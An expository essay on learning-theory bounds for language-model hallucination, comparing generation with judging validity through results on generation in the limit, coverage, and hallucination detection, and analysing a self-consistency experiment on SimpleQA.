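The proof of Theorem 1 can be adapted to training data that contains falsehoods. If a share $\eta$ of the training distribution is false and the valid IIV examples come from the rest, the lower bound on the generation error rate falls by at most $\eta$. With 5 percent false text, a bound of 20 percent would still be at least 15 percent. But the adapted bound doesn't include the falsehoods a model copies from its training data. A model that perfectly imitates text that is 5 percent false will be wrong 5 percent of the time, yet the bound can be close to zero if the falsehoods are a few popular ones.

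## Is judging an answer easier than producing one?

People often recognise a right answer more easily than they come up with one, and the theorem can look like a proof that this is always so. What it proves is narrower. Rearranged, Theorem 1 says that

$$\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{err} + \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} + \delta\right)$$

If a calibrated model errs in 2 percent of its outputs, and errors far outnumber valid texts, then the classifier made from its probabilities has an IIV error rate of at most about 1 percent. The theorem applies only to this classifier, so it doesn't imply that anything able to generate valid text can also judge it, or that trained models judge answers better than they produce them.

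Kalai and colleagues come close to the general claim in the preprint, where they write that generating valid outputs "is harder than classifying output validity". The corresponding sentence in the *Nature* article adds the qualifier "for calibrated LLMs", without which the claim is false.

### Generating without being able to judge

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes generation as a game between an adversary and a learner. Both know a numbered list of candidate languages, which may be infinite, and each language is an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner outputs a string that the adversary hasn't revealed. The learner can check whether a string belongs to a given candidate, but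 nobody tells it whether its outputs belong to the target. It generates in the limit if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the target.

Mark Gold introduced an older version of the game in 1967, in which the learner has to name the target instead. The learner identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is always right. Gold proved that for some quite simple lists no learner can do this, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which lists allow it. Every language on the list must contain a finite "tell-tale" set of strings, and no proper subset of that language on the list may contain the whole set. Most interesting lists don't meet this condition.

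Kleinberg and Mullainathan use arithmetic progressions of integers to illustrate the difficulty. Some of these progressions start at a number and go up forever, while others extend in both directions. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "all integers from 0 upward". The learner must eventually guess this, since it may be the target. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 upward", then reveals −2, and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary reveals every integer, so the target is the set of all integers and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

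Yet a learner needs only two examples to generate valid members of these progressions. After seeing 10 and 16, it can keep adding 6 to the largest number revealed so far. The result is always valid because the gap between two members is always a multiple of the target's step. But the learner can't tell whether 13 is valid, because 13 belongs to the progression if the step is 1 or 3 but not if it is 2 or 6.

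The difficulty of judging in this game depends on whether the judge must eventually be right about each string separately or, from some point on, about all strings at once. A learner can meet the first standard by calling a string valid once it has appeared and invalid until then, but at any given moment it is wrong about every valid string it hasn't seen. A useful judge would have to meet the second standard, which is as hard as identification. Given such a judge, the learner could compare its verdicts on the first $t$ strings with each candidate, choose the first candidate that agrees, and increase $t$ each round. It would eventually settle on the target.

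Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can generate in the limit from every countable list, even those that don't allow identification. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes their algorithm. In each round, it considers candidates that contain every string revealed so far and arranges some of them in a sequence so that each lies inside the ones before it. In round $n$, it outputs an unseen string from the last language in this sequence that is among the first $n$ on the list. After enough rounds, the target is in the sequence and all the later languages are subsets of it, so any string from them is valid, although the learner cannot tell when this point has been reached.

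The method has two drawbacks. At first the learner draws on languages that are too broad and produces invalid strings, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination. Later it may generate from smaller and smaller parts of the target language, as in mode collapse, where a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs.

If the list is finite, the number of examples that the generator needs can be fixed in advance. Suppose the only candidates are the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. A generator can output even-length strings from the start without error. But no fixed number of examples is enough for a learner to identify the target, because an odd-length string may still follow any number of even-length ones.

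### Generation and prediction

Identification demands more than ordinary classification does, so *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) compares generation with prediction, which is closer to the IIV problem. A predictor receives examples labelled as inside or outside the target and then labels new ones. In the standard model, PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, it must reach any desired error rate with high probability, from a number of random examples that doesn't depend on the target. This is possible exactly when the class of languages has finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. Li and colleagues find that some classes allow generation but not prediction, and others the reverse.

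Two classes from their paper show how this can happen. In one, every language contains zero, all the negative integers and an arbitrary set of positive integers. Generation is trivial because −1, −2, −3 and so on are always valid, but prediction is impossible because knowing the labels of some positive integers doesn't help predict the others.

The other class divides the positive integers into blocks of increasing length: {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, and so on. Each language consists of one block together with either all the even negative integers or all the odd ones. A predictor only has to learn the block and whether the negative integers are even or odd, and it soon learns both from labelled examples. A generator sees only valid numbers, so if the adversary begins by revealing a whole block of a thousand numbers, the generator still has to guess whether the valid negative integers are even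 or odd.

Li and colleagues measure this difficulty by the closure dimension, which is the largest number of distinct examples that can leave only finitely many strings certain to be valid. A learner can generate without error after a fixed number of examples exactly when this dimension is finite, and for the class of blocks it is infinite. The generator still succeeds in the limit, since a negative number must eventually appear, but no number of examples fixed in advance is always enough.

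These comparisons don't isolate the difficulty of the two tasks, because the predictor gets labelled errors and the generator doesn't. In Kalai and colleagues' reduction, by contrast, the generator and the classifier come from the same model, so both depend on the same training text.

### Coverage restores the difficulty

None of these generators contradicts Theorem 1, because they avoid errors by leaving out most of what is valid. Suppose half of a model's training text consists of sums and the other half of birthdays. The model has learned to add but knows none of the birthdays, and it produces only correct sums, including many it has never seen. As a judge, it rejects every true sentence about a birthday, so its miss rate is 0.5, but its calibration gap $\delta$ is also 0.5, and the two cancel in the bound. If a model with the same knowledge matched the proportions of its training text,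 half its output would be about birthdays, and nearly all of that half would be wrong.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) adds a coverage requirement to Kleinberg and Mullainathan's framework. The training examples are now drawn at random from a distribution that gives every string in the target language some probability. A generator has breadth if it can produce every valid string missing from its training data, and it is consistent if it can produce nothing else. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had left open whether a learner could achieve both.

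For lists of languages that don't allow identification, a generator can't achieve both consistency and breadth if a program can determine whether it can produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this condition holds for every system that writes one token at a time, including a language model that calls other software. If breadth isn't required, the probability that the generator is inconsistent can fall exponentially with the number of examples for any countable list.

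The idea behind the proof is to turn the generator into a judge. If a generator can produce exactly the unseen strings of the target, then a string is valid exactly when it is in the training data or the generator can produce it. Checking one string after another would eventually distinguish the target from every other candidate, which is known to be impossible for these lists. This is very close to the reduction of Kalai and colleagues, with a threshold of zero in place of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. (The version with random examples takes more work, because the proof also has to show that learners who can't identify the target in Gold's game can't do so from random draws either.)

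Weakening the coverage requirement slightly doesn't help much. Kalavasis and colleagues consider generators that may leave out finitely many valid strings, and generators whose range only has to be closer to the target than to any other language on the list. For generators that eventually stop changing, both are impossible for the same lists as full coverage.

However, this result doesn't limit how *often* a generator errs. A single false string with a probability of one in a trillion makes it inconsistent. Language models usually calculate probabilities with a function that never reaches zero, so they can produce every string unless the developer truncates the distribution. They therefore have breadth and hallucinate in this sense, however good they are. Theorem 1 does apply to error rates, but it requires a small $\delta$ and a finite set of plausible texts.

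Later work has found that a learner can eventually stop making errors and still cover much of the target language. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei achieves coverage of one half for every countable list of languages. This means that, with the target's strings in a fixed order, the learner eventually outputs at least about half of the first $n$, for large $n$. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it isn't allowed to repeat strings that the adversary has revealed. Coverage here builds up over infinitely many rounds, whereas Kalavasis and colleagues require it of a single trained generator.

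Allowing errors that never stop but become ever rarer can increase coverage further. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, study an adversary that reveals only part of the target. If the adversary reveals a tenth, the best known guarantee for a learner that must eventually stop making errors is 5 percent coverage. If errors may continue at a rate that falls to zero, their algorithm guarantees 90 percent. It mostly makes safe choices and occasionally tries a string that may be wrong.

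Some uncountable collections of languages make errors unavoidable at a constant rate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* shows that for every rate above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection for which that rate is the lowest a learner can achieve. For one collection, the adversary can prevent any given learner from ever producing a valid string.

All these theories describe what happens with unlimited data. Under that condition, a model's errors about a fixed set of birthdays also disappear, because every birthday eventually appears in the training text. The theories therefore don't predict how often a model trained on finite text will err. They do establish that whether generating is harder than judging depends on how much of the valid text the generator has to cover.

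### When the target isn't on the list

The results so far assume that the data come from one of the listed languages. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, drop this assumption, and the order of difficulty appears to change again. Their learner receives random strings from any distribution. In what they call weak identification, it has to find the listed language most likely to contain a new string from that distribution. As long as such a language exists, the expected gap between its probability and that of the learner's choice decreases almost exponentially with the number of examples.

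In the same setting, for any generation algorithm, there is a distribution on which it has at least a 99 percent chance of failing to produce a new valid string at infinitely many sample sizes. Naming a language no longer helps with generation, because every language on the list may contain infinitely many strings that the distribution never produces.

This doesn't make judging easier than generating, because weak identification doesn't penalise a language for containing invalid strings. If the set of all strings is on the list, a learner can get a perfect score by always choosing it, and a judge who relied on that choice would accept everything. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju point out this weakness and study a stricter version, in which the learner must find a language that contains no smaller language with an equally good score. They need an additional condition on the data for that version,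 related to Angluin's tell-tale sets.

### Can a program detect hallucination from true text alone?

A judge might also have to decide whether a particular language model hallucinates at all. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study this task in Gold's framework in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The detector sees the strings of the target one by one and can check whether the model can output a given string. From some point on, it must be right about whether all of the model's possible outputs are valid. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly for the lists that allow identification, so it is harder than generating.

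A learner could use a detector to identify the target language by giving it each candidate language in turn, as if that were the model's set of outputs. A candidate passes if the detector finds nothing invalid in it and it contains every string revealed so far. Candidates with strings outside the target eventually fail the first test, and those missing some of the target's strings eventually fail the second. The learner can therefore settle on the first candidate that keeps passing.

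Conversely, a learner that has identified the target language can check the model's outputs against it one at a time. Suppose the languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. If the target is the multiples of k, the smallest number revealed will eventually be k, and the detector then only has to look for an output that isn't a multiple of k. Karbasi and colleagues use this list as an example where no detector exists, but that must be a mistake, because the list meets Angluin's condition and their own theorem then implies that a detector exists.

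They also prove that detection is possible for every countable list if the detector also sees false strings, each correctly labelled. They take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is limited because their labelled stream eventually includes every string, so a detector can wait until one of the model's false outputs appears labelled "false". The proof shows that labelled errors contain information that true text lacks, but not that a detector could generalise from a modest number of them.

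The impossibility result also matters less for everyday fact-checking than the title suggests. The detector must flag a model as hallucinating even if only one output among billions is false. An IIV classifier judges one text at a time and may make some errors, so a program could catch most false sentences even where detection in this strict sense is impossible.

### Do trained models judge better than they generate?

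Raw error rates don't show whether judging an answer is easier than producing one. Blind guessing succeeds far more often in judging, so nearly any model will seem better at it. For questions with many possible answers, it is fairer to double the judging error rate on the balanced set of valid and invalid answers before comparing it with the generation error rate.

An experiment in the *Nature* article gives some idea of how well recent models can judge their own answers. Kalai and colleagues had each of the four models from their SimpleQA test answer every question twice, then judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first counted as the model's answer. Otherwise, the model abstained. The published scores imply these rates, as percentages of all questions.

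| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and one third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed between 8 and 27 percent of the right ones.

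This kind of judging uses only the model's output probabilities. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.7, a second independent attempt will repeat it 70 percent of the time. A program that accepts an answer whenever the second attempt agrees therefore accepts it with the same probability that the model gives it. The classifier with a random threshold in the proof of Theorem 4 does the same. In the experiment, however, the model itself decides whether two answers agree, and that decision can be wrong.

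A model that spread its guesses evenly over hundreds of wrong dates would hardly ever repeat one. Judging by the wrong answers that passed the check, three of these models seem to have repeated about a third of their wrong answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 about two thirds. Many of their errors are therefore falsehoods that the model favours, which have little effect on the IIV error rate however often the model produces them.

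Another version of the experiment comes closer to testing judgement. The models were told never to abstain, and each picked whichever of its two answers it judged better. This raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, for instance from 71 to 73 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

In the table, Gemini's first answer was right but failed the check on about 10 percent of the questions. By symmetry, its second answer was right and the first wrong on about another 10 percent. Always choosing correctly in these cases would have raised its accuracy to about 81 percent, while choosing at random would have left it at 71. Its actual accuracy was 73 percent, which means it chose correctly in about 60 percent of these cases. The same calculation gives slightly less than 60 percent for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

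These estimates are rough, because the published scores are rounded and the two versions used different instructions. They also concern the hardest cases for a judge, where the model has already given two conflicting answers. Even so, they don't fit the idea that models can reliably recognise a right answer they have produced.

Judges that use more than a model's outputs can do better. Karbasi and colleagues describe a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained on a model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, using sentences marked as correct or incorrect. The classifier was far more accurate than methods based on output probabilities. Karbasi and colleagues also cite Kamoi and colleagues, who found that language models were poor at judging other models' answers, and Tyen and colleagues, who found that a small amount of human feedback made models much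 better at detecting hallucinations.

In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues for evidence that a model's internal activations and its answers to questions in ordinary language both help predict whether it is right. So whether judging is easier than producing in practice depends on whose answers the judge assesses and whether it has access to the model's internal activations.

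### Why a better or worse judge doesn't contradict the theorem

The classifier in Theorem 1 uses only the probabilities of complete outputs. The theorem would still hold if researchers found a more accurate classifier inside the same network, because it doesn't require its classifier to be the best available.

Suppose the model that lacks 200 of the 1,000 birthdays contains the missing dates in its hidden states, but those dates don't affect what it writes. A classifier trained on the hidden states might then have an IIV error rate of zero. The classifier made from the output probabilities would still have a rate of 0.1, and the model's generation error rate would remain 0.1995, as the theorem requires.

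A result like this would help identify the cause of the errors. If the birthdays were missing from the training text, no judge could do better than chance on them, whatever part of the network it examined. A judge's success would therefore show that the information did reach the network, so the developer could in principle reduce the errors without collecting more data. If a judge fails, the information may still be in a part of the network that its designers didn't examine.

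A model that judges badly when asked in words doesn't contradict the theorem either. The question "Is this sentence true?" turns judging into another generation task, with "yes" and "no" as the possible outputs. A base model could assign the right probability to every true birthday sentence and zero to every false one, yet answer such questions at random because its training text contained nothing like them. The IIV classifier built from its probabilities would still be perfect. The theorem doesn't relate a model's error rates on different kinds of prompts.

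The theorem's classifier needs the model's probabilities, and a system can generate well without making them available. A program can easily produce a number with exactly two large prime factors by choosing two primes and multiplying them. Nobody knows a fast way to tell such a number from a product of three large primes. The program never makes an error, but its probabilities don't help with judging a given number, because finding that number's probability means finding its factors. Theorem 1 still applies, since it sets no limit on computing time, but the classifier would be too slow to use.

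An ordinary language model calculates the probability of each word as it goes along, so the probability of a whole answer is easy to compute. This isn't feasible for a model that reasons at length before it answers, because the probability of its final answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many to add up. Researchers can only estimate the sum by sampling many answers, and estimating a probability near 1/364 would take thousands of samples per question.

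### How to test the inequality directly

The inequality is a theorem, so no measurement could refute it. A direct test would measure each term for a real model and show how much of the model's error rate the bound accounts for.

Questions with a short list of possible answers make this practical. Researchers could take 10,000 people with known birthdays, sampled in proportion to how often their birthdays appear in the training text, and have a base model calculate the probability of each of the 365 dates for each person. That would take 3.65 million calculations. Rescaling each person's probabilities to add up to one would leave abstentions out of the test. Researchers could then calculate the generation error rate, and the miss rate and false-alarm rate at a threshold of 1/364. They could also calculate $\delta$ if the training text always gives the true date.

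Suppose the true date is above the threshold for 70 percent of the people, and the model gives 80 percent of its probability to dates above it. On average, the classifier accepts 20 of the 364 wrong dates for each person. The miss rate is then 0.30, the false-alarm rate 0.055 and $\delta$ 0.1, so Theorem 2 gives a lower bound of about 0.25 on the model's error rate. If the actual rate were 0.45, the bound would account for a little over half of it. The rest would come mostly from wrong dates to which the model gives high probability.

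The test would have to report the miss rate and $\delta$ separately, because they partly cancel. The miss rate is $1 - p(\mathcal{T})$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of outputs above the threshold. In the version of the bound that keeps the sign of the calibration gap, the training distribution therefore drops out altogether:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \left(1 - \hat{p}(\mathcal{T})\right) + \text{false-alarm rate} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}$$

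In the example this is $0.2 + 0.055 - 0.003$, which again gives about 0.25. Anyone who can list the wrong answers can calculate it without knowing how well the model recognises true ones, so the bound alone is not evidence that poor classification causes the errors. Such evidence would require a high miss rate or false-alarm rate in the test, together with a small $\delta$.

The researchers could then give the same balanced set of true and false dates to other judges, such as a classifier trained on the model's hidden states or the model itself when asked in words, and compare their error rates directly. If they trained the model themselves, they could also leave some birthdays out of the training text. No judge should do better than chance on those, and one that did would reveal a pattern in the data that the researchers had missed.

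Kalai and colleagues don't report such a measurement in either version of their paper. In the *Nature* article, they write that the experiments of Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. Those experiments didn't measure an IIV error rate, so they are evidence about the setting of Theorem 3 but don't show how closely Theorem 1's bound matches the error rate of a real base model.
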